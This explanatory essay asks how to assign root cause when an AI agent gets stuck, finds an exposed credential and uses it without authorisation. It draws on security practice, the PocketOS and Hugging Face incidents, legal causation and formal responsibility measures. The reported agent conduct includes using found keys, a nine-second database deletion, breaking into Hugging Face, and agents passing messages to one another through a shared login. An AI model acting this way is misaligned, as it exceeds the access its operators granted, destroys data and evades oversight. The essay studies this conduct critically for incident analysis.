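# Assigning root cause when an AI agent uses exposed credentials

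## What happens in these incidents, and what "root cause" means

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, such as a command line, a web browser or a company's internal software. It carries out a task over many steps and decides those steps itself. In 2026 several organisations described damaging incidents in which an agent got stuck on its assigned task, found a password or access token that somebody had left readable, and used it although nobody had told it to. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* describes one at PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car-rental firms. In a much larger incident in July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets.

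After an incident like this, someone writes a postmortem, an account of what went wrong and what will change, and usually names a root cause in it. Security teams typically name the exposed password. They formed that habit with software that did not choose what to look for, and it is an open question whether it suits AI agents, which do.

### Credentials and scope

A credential is anything a computer system accepts as proof that its bearer may act, such as a password, a cryptographic key, or a token (a string of characters that a program sends with its requests). The glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, includes the older and broader sense, "evidence attesting to one's right to credit or authority".

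A credential's scope is the set of actions it permits. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012), the technical standard for letting one application act in another on a user's behalf, explains the idea with a printing service. A user wants the service to fetch her photos from a photo-sharing site. If she gave it her password, the service could do anything in the account that she can, and she could revoke its access only by changing the password, which would also lock out every other service that uses it. Instead, the photo site issues the printing service its own token, with a limited scope and lifetime. The user grants the scope, and the site's server enforces it.

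Owners are often wrong about what their tokens can do. The founder of PocketOS, quoted in The Daily WTF's *Empty Pockets*, wrote that his company had created its token to manage web domains and had no idea that it also permitted deletions. *Keys on Doormats* (Demir, Vekaria and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar case, involving a developer whose firmware is used in drones and toys worldwide. He knew his token was exposed but told the researchers that it could only read public code. When he checked, he found that it had full access.

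Many tokens are also bearer tokens. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework: Bearer Token Usage* (Jones and Hardt, 2012) defines a bearer token as one that any party in possession of it can use in any way that any other party in possession can. The holder does not have to prove anything further. This is convenient for programs that communicate frequently, but it also means that anyone who finds a lost token can use it just as a thief could.

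### How credentials come to lie in the open

The simplest way for a credential to be exposed is for a developer to type a key into a program, because that is quicker than storing it properly, and then publish the program. Even people who should know better make this mistake. KrebsOnSecurity (2026) reported in May that a contractor for CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, had kept a public code repository containing credentials to several highly privileged government cloud accounts.

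Other routes are harder to notice. Demir and colleagues scanned the landing pages of about 10 million popular websites and found 1,748 working credentials for 14 services, including cloud hosting and payments. Most of the exposures (84%) were in JavaScript, the code that a site sends to every visitor's browser, and 62% of those were in bundles, files that a build tool assembles from many smaller ones before publication. A developer can keep a key out of the source code, as the guidelines advise, and still publish it if a misconfigured option copies it into the bundle, which a scan of the source code would not detect.

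In the same study, exposed credentials remained readable for 12 months on average, and the longest-lived for at least 60 months. The researchers wrote to the owners, and within two weeks half of the credentials had been removed from the pages, but only about a quarter had stopped working. Deleting a key from a page leaves cached and archived copies in place, so a key that its owner has deleted but not revoked is still exposed.

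Exposed credentials vary widely in how much access they give. The 119 working tokens for GitHub, the code-hosting site, together gave access to 9,720 repositories, 4,270 of them private. Some tokens gave access to none, and one gave access to 3,496.

Estimates of the overall scale are larger but less certain. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) counts 28.65 million new secrets in public GitHub code in 2025, up 34% on the year before. GitGuardian's business is detecting such leaks, and these counts depend heavily on what qualifies as a secret. Demir and colleagues began with about 2 million strings that looked like credentials, and the services confirmed fewer than one in a thousand. Most of the rest were harmless identifiers that happened to match a pattern. But the researchers tested only 14 services, so their confirmed count is a lower bound.

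GitGuardian's figures on internal sources may matter more for agents, because an agent that works inside a company reads this material. GitGuardian found at least one secret in 32.2% of companies' internal repositories, compared with 5.6% of public ones. It also found that about 28% of leaks occur only in places such as chat and project-management tools.

### The sequence, and who controls each step

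The incidents run through five steps. Four parties have some control over them.

1. Somebody exposes a credential. This step belongs to the credential owner, the party to whom a service issued the credential and who was meant to keep it secret.

2. The agent meets an obstacle. A file is missing, or the agent's own login does not permit the next action. The operator, the person or organisation that runs the agent, controls this step, since the operator sets the task, the tools and the permissions. Operators do not always know that they have set an impossible task.

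3. The agent searches and finds the credential. The operator decides which folders and websites the agent can read. The model developer, the company that trained the model, influences what the agent does when the direct route fails, whether it stops and reports or looks for another way in. Sometimes there is hardly any search: the agent opens a settings file for an ordinary reason and the key is in it. That is a different event from combing a disk for keys, even though everything afterwards may look identical.

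4. The agent uses the credential. Control lies with the same two parties, the developer through training and the operator through the harness, which is the software around the model that supplies its instructions and tools and can hold an action until a person approves it. An agent can also find a key and leave it alone, which is why finding and using need to be separate steps.

5. The receiving system obeys. This is the business of the service provider, whose system accepts the credential and carries out the request. With a bearer token the server checks that the token is valid and that its scope covers the request, and if both hold it complies. The provider can ask for more, for instance a second proof of identity or a confirmation before a large deletion. It also decides how narrow a scope its customers can choose in the first place, so it has a hand in the consequences of the first step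 as well.

One company can hold several of these roles. PocketOS was both the operator and the credential owner. OpenAI trained and ran the models that broke into Hugging Face, while the exposed tokens belonged to Hugging Face's users. A company with two roles has some freedom to choose which one its postmortem examines.

Hardt's standard defines its own roles, and none of them fits this agent. A "client" is an application that makes requests on the owner's behalf and with the owner's authorization. An agent with a found token sends the same requests without that authorization, and nothing in the token lets the server tell the difference.

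### Granted access and found access

Agents also do damage with access that people gave them on purpose, and these cases are often grouped in reports with those involving exposed credentials. Suppose an operator gives an agent the key to a customer database and asks it to remove duplicates, and it removes the wrong records. The agent used the access for its intended purpose, and the only problem was that it did the work badly.

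Using granted access for another purpose is a different matter. OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face incident (2026) gives an example. OpenAI had given its agents a shared login for fetching software packages, and the agents used it to leave messages for one another. The tokens of Hugging Face users were instead found access, because they were readable on the public internet but nobody had ever issued them to OpenAI or its agents.

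Root cause is hard to assign in cases of found access because two things go wrong. Somebody left a key readable, and an agent used a key that nobody had given it. Cases where an agent uses granted access for another purpose are a helpful comparison, because the agent still departs from what the operator intended, but no key was exposed. If investigators attribute the departure to the agent's training or instructions in those cases, they need a reason not to do the same when a key was exposed.

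Permission to read a folder is not permission to use every key in it, just as a cleaner's access to an office is not permission to use the cheque book in the drawer. The distinction can be hard to see when the folder is on the operator's own disk, because the operator may feel that the agent was only using what it had. A workable test is whether anyone entitled to decide had meant this agent to use this credential.

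Investigators do not yet have a settled place to record how an agent got the credentials it used. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) lists what developers should retain for investigators, including how the agent gained access to each tool. Its examples are a tool with no access requirements, credentials from the user, credentials from the developer, and an account that the agent created. They do not include credentials that the agent found. These are only examples, so the omission proves little, but a form based on them would have no box for the incidents discussed here.

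### Cause, remedy, blame and liability

In this invented example, a museum asks an agent to correct the opening hours on its ticket website, which an outside company hosts. The agent's own login does not allow it to edit that page. In a shared folder, the agent finds a key that an employee saved two years earlier, and it uses the key to open the site's settings. While changing the hours, it also resets the booking calendar, which erases three hundred bookings.

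Several things caused the loss. The key was in the folder, its scope covered the calendar as well as the hours, the agent looked for a key and used it, and the ticket company's system carried out the reset without requiring confirmation. If any one of these had been different, the bookings would probably have survived.

The remedy depends on what someone can change and how easily. The museum can revoke the key in a minute but cannot retrain the model. It will therefore revoke the key, and should, but that choice is weak evidence about how much the key explains the incident.

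Blame depends on whether someone fell short of what others could fairly expect. If the museum's handbook had told staff to keep keys in that folder, saving the key there would still be a cause of the loss, but the employee would hardly be at fault. Legal liability is separate from both cause and blame, since the museum's contract with the ticket company might make it liable for losses from any action taken with its keys, even if nobody there was careless.

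Some investigating bodies keep these questions separate by rule. The US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates air crashes, does not set out to determine the "rights, liabilities, or blame of any person or entity", according to the federal regulation reproduced in FindLaw's *Nature of investigation*. NASA's investigations are meant to determine the cause and recommend how to prevent a recurrence. A company that writes a postmortem on its own agent has no such rule to follow and usually has a stake in all four questions.

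"Root cause" belongs partly to each of the first two. It is the condition at which investigators stop explaining and which they propose to correct. A contributing factor is a condition that helped cause the harm but that they do not name as the root. Investigators therefore have to decide where to stop. *Learning From NASA Mishaps*, a set of NASA training slides, distinguishes the proximate (immediate) cause from the intermediate and root causes behind it, which investigators look for by repeatedly asking why. The slides warn against stopping at the part or person that failed, because the underlying causes may go on producing similar mishaps.

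In the museum's case, repeatedly asking "why" can lead an investigator in two directions. The agent reset the calendar because it had a key that allowed this, and it had the key because an employee had saved it in a shared folder, which leads to questions about the museum's storage habits. The investigator can also ask why the agent went looking for a key when its own login failed, which leads to questions about its instructions and training. Asking "why" gives no reason to prefer one direction, so a report that names a single root cause has chosen one, whether or not its writers noticed.

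The agent's choice to search for the access and use it can matter when assigning root cause. "Choice" need not imply an inner life, only that the agent took this action when others were open to it, such as reporting that it could not finish. Ezell and colleagues use "cognitive error" in the same modest way, for a flaw in what an agent observably does. They place such errors closest to the incident, as products of the agent's design and training and of its surroundings. On this account, the agent's choice is never itself the root cause, but it can lead investigators to one on the model developer's or the operator's side that the exposed key would not lead them to.

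CyberScoop (2026) reported in *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* that OpenAI concluded the intrusion was as much a failure of alignment, the fit between a model's behaviour and what its developers intend, as of security. If the exposed key is the whole root cause, the credential owner has to fix the problem, and the matter closes when the key stops working. But if the model's search and its use of the key are also part of the root cause, the same model may repeat the same five steps with the next readable key it finds, quite possibly at a company that has never heard of the first incident.

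## Why security practice blames the misconfiguration

Security specialists settled on the exposed credential as the root cause long before AI agents existed. Jones and Hardt's standard for bearer tokens, which work for whoever holds them, shows why. A program that holds one must not leak it to unintended parties, because they could then use it. Jones and Hardt treat this as the main security consideration and base their more specific recommendations on it, but they place no duty on a stranger who finds a token.

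The non-profit organisation MITRE maintains the Common Weakness Enumeration, a public catalogue of flaws in software and hardware. Under the catalogue's guidance on "root cause mapping", people who document a vulnerability should match it to the underlying weakness in the product. The catalogue has an entry for writing a password into a program but none for the person who later uses the password, because it covers flaws, not acts.

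Security practice blames the misconfiguration partly because the owner of a leaked key can revoke it today but cannot change the character of whoever might find it.

Security engineers also assume that attackers are always present. Rescorla and Korver's 2003 guidelines for writers of internet standards assume that an attacker has almost complete control of the channel between two computers. Under that assumption, an attacker's arrival explains little about why one company lost its data and another did not, so engineers look for the flaw that let the attacker in.

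Blaming the last actor also tends to hide the flaw. A company that attributes a breach to "sophisticated criminals" gives itself no reason to look for the misconfiguration that let them in, meaning a setting that gave more access or less protection than the company intended.

These are good reasons, but the first two depend on the intruder being outside the defender's control. To Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents were outsiders like any others, so the convention applies unchanged. It fits OpenAI and PocketOS less well, because the agents were their own. An operator that treats its own agent as an outside threat leaves out a cause that it chose and can change.

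### The stop rule

Jens Rasmussen, a Danish researcher who studied human error in industrial plants, offered a more general explanation in 1990. An investigator works backwards from the damage, and because every cause has causes of its own, the events themselves don't determine where to stop. In Rasmussen's account, the investigator stops at a cause that is familiar enough to pass as a reasonable explanation and has a known cure. He called this a stop rule. *Event analysis and the problem of causality*, a related chapter by Rasmussen, calls the rule "pragmatic" and says that finding causes after the event depends on it.

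Rasmussen also thought that the stopping point depends on the purpose of the analysis. Someone who wants to assign responsibility traces the causes back until they find a person who made an error while in control of their own actions. Someone who wants to improve the system traces them back until they find something they can change. Two competent analysts can therefore agree on the facts of an accident and still report different "root causes".

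An exposed key fits the stop rule almost perfectly, because every security team has seen one before and can fix it in a minute. A model's tendency to look for another way in when its own login fails is much less familiar, and nobody can be sure that a given change in training will remove it. Investigators who follow the rule would therefore name the key as the root cause, even if the model's tendency contributed just as much to the damage.

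Rasmussen's account also leads to the testable prediction that companies that can retrain the model will name its behaviour as a cause more often than companies that only rent it. He argues that investigators stop at a cause they can fix, and only companies that can retrain the model can fix its behaviour.

### Blameless postmortems

Software companies also have reason to avoid naming the last actor as the root cause, because they need honest accounts from their staff. John Allspaw, then at the online marketplace Etsy, made this case in a 2012 post that now appears on Kitchen Soap as *Learning from Failure at Etsy*. If a company punishes the engineer who typed the command that triggered a failure, other engineers learn to keep quiet about what they did and what they expected to happen. Managers then know less about how the work is actually done, weaknesses stay hidden, and another failure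 becomes more likely.

Allspaw's remedy is the blameless postmortem, in which engineers can describe their actions and assumptions in detail without fear of punishment. It rests on the idea that an action made sense to the person at the time, or they would not have taken it. Saying what the engineer should have done, however satisfying, doesn't explain why they did something else. Allspaw wants investigators to look for that explanation, the "second story", in which human error is the effect of weaknesses deeper in the organisation.

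He includes among his principles a "discretionary space" in which people can decide whether to act, and those decisions are judged in hindsight. Engineers remain accountable in that they must explain the failure and help prevent another.

*Postmortem Culture*, a chapter in Google's book on keeping large services running, makes the same practice a rule. Postmortem writers assume that everyone involved had good intentions and "did the right thing with the information they had". They look for why someone's information was wrong or incomplete, on the principle that a company can fix systems and processes but cannot "fix" people. Google still expects a postmortem to record the root cause or causes, and its reviewers ask whether the root cause was "sufficiently deep".

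Investigators may extend this practice to agents too readily, because a postmortem that omits the agent's decision appears to be properly blameless. Engineers who fear blame may hide what they did, but that gives little reason to overlook an agent's actions, since a model has no job to lose and investigators can usually read a log of what it did. Google's other principle, that you can fix systems but not people, also applies differently here, since a developer can retrain a model, and an operator can replace it or change its instructions.

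Allspaw's method suits agents fairly well, though his reason for leniency does not. Investigators can ask why using a found key "made sense" to an agent, given its instructions and training, without blaming anyone, and the answers lead to things that somebody can change. A postmortem that skips the agent's decision also leaves out the "second story" of why that decision made sense.

Engineers also need protection from blame. Allspaw wrote for people like the employee who saved a key in a shared folder, and writing "the root cause was an exposed credential" can come close to naming that employee. Amazon went further when it called an outage involving its own coding agent "user error".

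### Cook's objection to a single root cause

Richard Cook, a physician who studied patient safety, argues in *How Complex Systems Fail* that it is a mistake to search for a root cause. Hospitals, power stations and transport networks have many layers of defence, so one small failure is rarely enough to cause a catastrophe. Several failures have to combine, each necessary but not sufficient alone. Cook concludes that the root cause of an accident cannot be isolated, and that people who name one are meeting a social need to blame something specific.

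The text dates from 1998 to 2000, well before cloud computing, but software engineers adopted it. Allspaw agrees with it in *Each necessary, but only jointly sufficient* (Kitchen Soap, 2012), where he compares finding the root cause of a failure to finding that of a success. Few people would try to name the one thing that made a company's website work on a given day. He suggests that the idea of a single cause remains popular because engineers who are uncomfortable with failure want the investigation to be over, and because some failures are too complicated to keep in one's head. Dekker (2017) also says in *The Field Guide*, a handbook on investigating human error, that there is no such thing as a root or primary cause.

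Cook's objection applies equally to naming the key or the agent's choice as the sole root cause. On his view, an investigator at the museum should report every condition that the loss of the bookings depended on, from the key in the shared folder to the missing confirmation, without singling out any of them as the root cause.

After an accident, people usually block the last action in the chain. Cook also argues that this achieves little, because the particular combination of weaknesses was already unlikely to recur and the new safeguard makes the system more complicated. Revoking one key is a remedy of this kind, and so is telling the agent never to use that key again.

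This second argument is weaker for AI agents than for hospitals. Cook assumes that the mix of hidden failures changes constantly as people and equipment come and go. Exposed keys are more stable. The ones Demir and colleagues found on websites had stayed readable for a year on average. A model is more stable still, because thousands of customers may run identical copies of it. If one copy looks for keys when it gets stuck, the others probably will too, so the same combination of failures can recur in many places at once. Changing the model would then help more than Cook's general pessimism about such remedies suggests.

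Cook's position also has a practical gap. Companies have to decide which condition to work on first, and a list of necessary conditions does not tell them. Cook might reply that this is a decision about repair and should not be presented as a discovery about the cause. That seems right, but it leaves open whether a chosen act differs from the other conditions in a way that formal theories of causation can capture.

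### Web links that deleted things

The convention fits best when a program does what it was built to do and runs into a bad setup. The web has a written rule for this case. Every browser request includes a method, which names the kind of request. GET fetches a page, POST usually submits something, and DELETE asks the server to remove something. The HTTP standard classes GET as "safe".

thoughtbot's *HTTP Safety Doesn't Happen by Accident* reproduces the definition from an earlier version of the standard. A safe request is essentially read-only, and the client (the program that sends it) neither asks for nor expects any change on the server. A server may make a harmful change anyway, but the client "did not request that additional behavior and cannot be held accountable for it". One example in thoughtbot is a server that records every request in a log file until the storage fills up and the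 server crashes. Fielding, Nottingham and Reschke (2022), in *HTTP Semantics*, the current version of the standard, keep the definition in section 9.2.1.

In the older HTTP/1.0 wording, reproduced in Connected: Internet Encyclopedia's *Safe Methods*, the "user" cannot be held accountable. Later versions instead excuse the client, which may be a program with no user watching it. In a message to the HTTP working group, Kyle Rose suggested that the client is presumably excused because it cannot determine what the server really does with a request, whereas the server has or could get that information.

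In May 2005 Google tested the rule in public, apparently by accident, when it released Web Accelerator, a program that sped up browsing by fetching the pages behind links before the user clicked on them. Two days later the software company 37signals published a warning on its blog, Signal v. Noise, titled *Google Web Accelerator* (2005). Users of Backpack, its online organiser, had reported that their pages were disappearing. The company said the accelerator was following Backpack's "delete" links along with all the others. It also ignored the pop-up box that asked users to confirm.

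Passwords did not help, because the accelerator ran on the user's own computer and could reach whatever the user could. One reader wrote that the company database he administered had lost important sales leads the same morning. Readers were angry, but it was less clear what had happened. Another reader tried the program on pages with delete links and lost nothing, and a third suspected that Google was showing people copies of one another's pages.

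Readers disagreed about who was at fault. Ryan Tomayko blamed the site, arguing that a site that deletes things in response to GET has broken the standard. David Heinemeier Hansson of 37signals replied that the standard said only that GET "should not" have such effects, which left room for exceptions. Many developers had made one for pages behind a login, where they expected a human to click the links. He thought Google had ignored how people built websites: "Having a standard is not an excuse for not looking out the windows."

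Others thought that Google could easily have foreseen the trouble. Ian Bicking, a programmer, wrote that he had thought of the problem as soon as he heard of prefetching, and noted that Mozilla's browser prefetched pages only where a site had opted in. Mark Nottingham (2005), in *Prefetching (again)*, recalled that the technique had been a major research topic in the late 1990s and had caused controversy then too. Tomayko conceded that Google ought to make the program recognise common misuses of GET.

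The later standard holds the sites responsible. Fielding and colleagues require a page's owner to disable an unsafe action, such as deletion, when it is accessed through a safe request, since automated processes such as prefetching would otherwise trigger it. But they also recommend that a robot's requests include a contact address, so that a server's owner can reach the person responsible for running the robot.

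This excuse seldom applies to an agent that uses a key it found. The accelerator sent a request that, under a published rule, should have changed nothing. An agent that uses a key to delete a database is requesting the deletion, and it can often read in the service's documentation what the command does. The excuse may still apply to part of an incident. If the museum's agent asked only to change the opening hours, and the ticket company's system cleared the calendar as an undocumented side effect, the agent did not request the loss of the bookings, though it did use a key that nobody had given it.

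### The confused deputy

In 1988 the computer scientist Norm Hardy described a program that misused its authority without choosing to. The program was a compiler, which turns written code into something a machine can run, and it belonged to a company that sold time on its computers. The company had given the compiler permission to write to a protected folder so that it could store usage statistics there. The folder also held the company's billing records.

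Customers could tell the compiler where to put its debugging output. One customer gave the name of the billing file. The customer wasn't allowed to write to that file, but the compiler was, and it overwrote the bills.

Hardy called the compiler a "confused deputy". It worked for two masters, with some authority from each, and could not specify whose authority it was using for a particular file. He blamed this arrangement rather than the compiler's code. A programmer could have patched the code with special checks, but the next file would have needed more. His solution required whoever named a file to also hand over the right to use it, so that a customer without that right could no longer use the compiler's.

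Agents are often confused deputies. For example, an operator gives an agent broad access to a mail account, and the agent follows an instruction in a stranger's email using the operator's authority. Hardy's diagnosis and remedy both fit such a case well.

Hardy's confused deputy is a weaker match for an agent that finds a key. In his example, the company had deliberately given the compiler its authority, and a customer supplied the name of the file it overwrote. When an agent gets stuck, searches for a key and uses it, nobody has given it that authority or directed it to the target. Hardy's remedy would still reduce the damage, because a system that ties each right to a particular request leaves fewer exposed keys that work for anyone. But how people assigned authority explains less here, because the agent obtained the crucial authority itself.

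### Capital One and the person who chose

In security practice, a misconfiguration has never excused a human intruder. In 2019 Paige Thompson, a former Amazon engineer, copied data about roughly 100 million people in the United States and 6 million in Canada from Capital One, an American bank that stored the data on Amazon's cloud. She had searched for Amazon cloud customers with misconfigured systems, and a misconfigured firewall at the bank let her obtain credentials that the bank's settings allowed to access the data.

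A typical postmortem would name the firewall as the root cause. Capital One's regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, also faulted the bank. In August 2020 it fined Capital One 80 million dollars for moving important operations to the cloud without first setting up an effective way to assess the risks, and for not correcting the problems in time.

In June 2022 a jury in Seattle convicted Thompson of wire fraud, gaining unauthorised access to protected computers and damaging one. Her lawyers had argued that she was a researcher looking for security flaws. She was held responsible for the access even though the bank's mistake had made it possible, and the bank was fined as well.

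The two results are compatible because the regulator and the jury were answering different questions. This division also explains why a security report could focus on the firewall and omit the intruder with little loss. Its writers knew that computer-misuse statutes applied to the person who had gone through it.

No court will try an agent, so if a postmortem leaves out the agent's decision because security postmortems always leave out the intruder's, perhaps nobody will examine it. The operator and the developer can still be held responsible for the decision, but someone has to record it first.

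### How VERIS records an error and a deliberate act

Security analysts already have a vocabulary that separates the two. Verizon developed VERIS, the Vocabulary for Event Recording and Incident Sharing, and uses it to classify incidents in its annual data breach report. For each incident, an analyst records the actor, the action, the asset and how the asset was affected, such as whether somebody disclosed or altered data. The actor can be external, internal or a business partner, and the analyst can also record a motive.

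Actions have their own categories. "Error" covers things people did wrongly or left undone by accident, including misconfiguration. "Hacking" includes the use of stolen credentials. "Misuse" covers the use of entrusted access in ways its owner did not intend, including unapproved workarounds.

In VERIS, an incident can have more than one actor and more than one action. An analyst could code the Capital One breach as both an error by an internal actor, who misconfigured the firewall, and hacking by an external actor, who used the resulting credentials. VERIS has no field that requires the analyst to choose one of them as the root cause.

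The museum's loss could be recorded in the same form. The employee who saved the key made an error. The analyst would have to classify the agent's action as misuse if its access was granted, or as hacking if it was found. If a human employee had done what the agent did, the motive would probably be "convenience", which VERIS lists alongside money, espionage and grudges. The actor categories are harder to apply to the agent because they were designed for people and organisations. If analysts leave the agent out for that reason, they will record only an internal error, and later counts of the causes of such incidents will include only misconfigurations.

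## Whether a chosen act changes the cause

Cook advises listing every condition that a loss depended on and singling out none. But when one person carelessly makes a harm possible and another then brings it about on purpose, judges usually treat the second person's act as the cause. If the same reasoning applied to AI agents, a postmortem that named the exposed key as the root cause would often be wrong.

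### Free, deliberate and informed acts

The classic statement of the rule is in *Causation in the Law* (1959), by the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré. Their starting point, as Lipton explains in *Causation Outside the Law* (1992), is that courts rely on distinctions people already draw in ordinary life, particularly between causes and mere conditions. For Hart and Honoré, a cause is typically either something abnormal or a free, deliberate and informed human act. When such an act comes between somebody's carelessness and the harm, it usually breaks the causal chain, and the careless person does not count as having caused the harm. Summers, in *Commonsense Causation in the Law*, finds that later psychology experiments support both principles well.

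In one of Hart and Honoré's examples, A throws a lighted cigarette into the bracken near a forest. The fire is about to go out when B deliberately pours oil on it, and the forest burns down. Hart and Honoré hold that only B caused the forest fire. Two computer scientists, Chockler and Halpern, answer in *Responsibility and Blame* that it depends on what B would have done without A's fire. A's cigarette was also a cause if B acted only because the fire was there, but not if B would have started one anyway.

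The same question applies to an exposed key. An agent that would have kept looking until it found some way in is like the B who would have started a fire anyway, and the particular key explains little. If the agent opened a settings file for an ordinary reason and noticed a key there, the exposure explains much more.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* lists the conditions courts attach to the rule. The second person must act after the first, for motives that the first did not supply, and with serious fault, which usually means intending the harm. The act must be voluntary and uncoerced. The second person must also be a responsible agent, which excludes young children and people who are insane or very drunk.

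An AI agent that uses a key it found meets some of these conditions. It acts after the exposure, and Hugging Face gave OpenAI's agents no motive to break in. An operator has a weaker argument that its own agent's act broke the causal chain, because it set the task the agent was trying to finish. But a language model is not a responsible agent in the law's sense, so on a strict reading its act never breaks the chain, however deliberate it looks. The careless owner of the key therefore remains a cause, even where the same act by a person might have broken the chain.

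Hart and Honoré's rule also has an exception that would often lead to the same result if the intruder were human. A deliberate act does not break the chain of causation if the first party had a duty to guard against that very act. For example, a house-sitter who goes out and leaves the front door open cannot avoid responsibility by blaming the burglar, because keeping burglars out was part of the job.

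A related legal test is whether the harm was one of the risks that made the conduct careless. In the encyclopedia's example, somebody negligently drops a can of nitroglycerin. It doesn't explode, but it cuts a man's toe and he bleeds to death. Dropping the can was negligent because it might explode, so death from a cut falls outside that risk. Leaving a key exposed is careless because somebody might find and use it, so harm from that use falls within the risk. Tort law's rule on foreseeable acts supports the same conclusion.

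Under the exception, the owner of the key is still a cause, but so is whoever used it, just as a burglar is still a cause of the burglary.

### Five conditions that all score 1

Hart and Honoré relied on ordinary judgement, whereas Joseph Halpern and the computer scientist Judea Pearl defined causes formally, inside a model. The investigator describes the situation with variables and writes an equation for how each one depends on the others. In *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, Halpern (2014) gives the example of a forest fire. If either lightning or a dropped match is enough to start the fire, the fire variable equals the larger of the lightning and match variables. If the wood is so wet that both are needed, the fire variable equals the smaller.

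The loss of the museum's bookings fits the second pattern. Five variables each have the value 1 if the condition held and 0 if it did not:

- E: a key was exposed in the shared folder.
- W: its scope was wide enough to reset the calendar.
- N: the ticket company's system asked for no confirmation.
- S: the agent searched for another way in.
- U: the agent used the key it found.

The harm, H, is then min(E, W, N, S, U), which is 1 only if all five are 1. Changing any one to 0 saves the bookings, so each is a "but-for" cause, meaning that the harm would not have happened without it.

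The but-for test fails when a result has more support than it needs. If a candidate wins an election 11–0, no single vote made the difference, so under the but-for test no vote caused the victory. Halpern and Pearl ask whether the result would have depended on a given vote under some set of changes to the others. If five of the other ten voters had switched, the result would have been 6–5 and that vote would have been decisive. The same is true of every vote, so all eleven are causes. Their definition also requires that the cause and the result both happened, that the cause contains nothing superfluous, and that the result would have stayed the same under the imagined changes with the cause in place.

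Chockler and Halpern assign each cause a degree of responsibility of 1/(1 + k), where k is the smallest number of other changes needed to make that cause decisive. A condition that is not a cause gets 0. Each voter in the 11–0 election has a degree of 1/6, and each voter on the winning side of a 6–5 election has a degree of 1. Chockler (2016) reports in *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* that the measure matches how people allocate responsibility, at least qualitatively.

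In the museum case, k is zero for all five conditions, so each has a degree of 1. The formula therefore doesn't rank the key above the agent's act, or the reverse. Each degree measures how close a condition came to being decisive, not its share of a whole, so the degrees need not add up to 1. Chockler and Halpern concede that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name.

Their suggested refinements also leave the conditions tied. One gives the variables weights, since a person who dumps 900 pounds of rubbish on a porch seems more responsible for its collapse than one who dumps 100. The weighted formula divides a condition's weight by the sum of that weight and the weight of whatever else has to change. Here nothing else has to change, so each condition scores 1 whatever the weights are.

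They also mention the Shapley value, a method from game theory that averages what each contributor adds across every possible order of arrival. Since the harm needs all five conditions, only the last to arrive adds anything, and each is last in a fifth of the orders. Each condition therefore gets 1/5, so the shares add up to 1 but the conditions are still tied.

### More keys and more agents

The degrees of responsibility differ when there are several keys or several agents. Suppose the museum's folder holds four keys, any of which would have let the agent reset the calendar. On the but-for test, the museum could argue that none of the four exposures mattered, because removing any one key would have left three others. Chockler and Halpern's formula gives each exposure a degree of 1/4, because the three other keys have to be removed before a given one becomes decisive. With n keys, the degree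 is 1/n. The agent's search and its use of a key both keep a degree of 1.

Now suppose there is one key but m copies of the agent, and any of them would have used it. One copy's act is decisive only if the other m − 1 copies hold back, so each act has a degree of 1/m. But training gave all the copies the same disposition to look for keys when stuck and to use what they find. Without that disposition, none of them would have used the key. Nothing else has to change for the disposition to be decisive, so its degree stays at 1 however many copies there are.

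Investigators have a reason to look beyond the act recorded in the log, because stopping one copy of the agent achieves little if another would have done the same thing a minute later.

The argument assumes a model that leaves out which key the agent used. Logs usually record this, and a model that includes it gives different degrees of responsibility. Chockler and Halpern use the example of two children, Suzy and Billy, who both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it, but Billy's would have broken it otherwise. In a simple model, Suzy's throw has a degree of responsibility of 1/2. In a model that records whose rock hit the bottle, her throw has a degree of 1 and Billy's has 0.

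Suzy's degree is 1 only if the investigator allows a case in which she does not throw and Billy throws but misses. Billy never misses, so if the investigator rules that case out as unreasonable, her degree returns to 1/2. Likewise, the key the agent used has a degree of 1 or 1/n, depending on which cases the investigator allows, and the unused keys drop to 0. The same is true of the agents' acts if only one of them did the damage. The shared disposition has a degree of 1 in either model.

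The figure of 1/m depends on two technical assumptions. The investigator has to exclude the case of an agent acting on a disposition it does not have, and suppose that each agent could have lacked the opportunity to act. Both seem reasonable. Without the first, the formula would let the investigator remove the shared disposition while holding one agent's act in place. That single change would stop all the other agents, so each act would have a degree of 1/2 even with a thousand agents.

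The agents must also be able to replace one another. If one agent found the key and passed it to others that would never have searched for it, that agent's search is decisive again and its value returns to 1.

The result of a but-for test also depends on what replaces the disposition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises this difficulty for such tests in general. If a defendant destroyed a life preserver and a sailor drowned, should we imagine the life preserver intact or swept away by the sea? The bookings would have survived if we replaced the agents' model with a version that stops and reports a failed login, but not if we replaced it with a competitor's model that has the same habit.

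The same argument applies to shared causes outside the model. If one misconfigured build tool published all n keys, the tool's setting has a degree of 1, while each exposure has a degree of only 1/n. When m agents share a single key, the exposure of that key has a degree of 1, as does the disposition. The calculation can show that a disposition matters more than any one agent's act, but not that it matters more than the exposure.

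Halpern accepts that people can agree on the definition of a cause and still disagree about which model fits the facts, and he thinks they should argue about the model. He adds that nobody can use a model with no variable for smoking to show that smoking caused someone's lung cancer. Likewise, investigators can't identify the agent's disposition as a cause if their postmortem leaves it out.

### Why people still pick one cause

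An event also has far too many but-for conditions for a report to list them all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Henry VIII's obesity was probably necessary for England's defeat of the Spanish Armada. Some philosophers think the way people choose among such conditions has nothing to do with causation, and David Lewis dismissed it as "invidious discrimination".

Hitchcock and Knobe (2009) argue in *Cause and Norm* that the choice serves a purpose. They describe an experiment about a receptionist who keeps pens on her desk. Administrative assistants are allowed to take them, and professors regularly do too, although they are not allowed to. One morning an assistant and a professor each take a pen, and the receptionist later has none left when she needs to write down an important message. Both acts were necessary for the problem. On a seven-point scale, people's average agreement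 that the professor caused the problem was 5.2, compared with 2.8 for the assistant.

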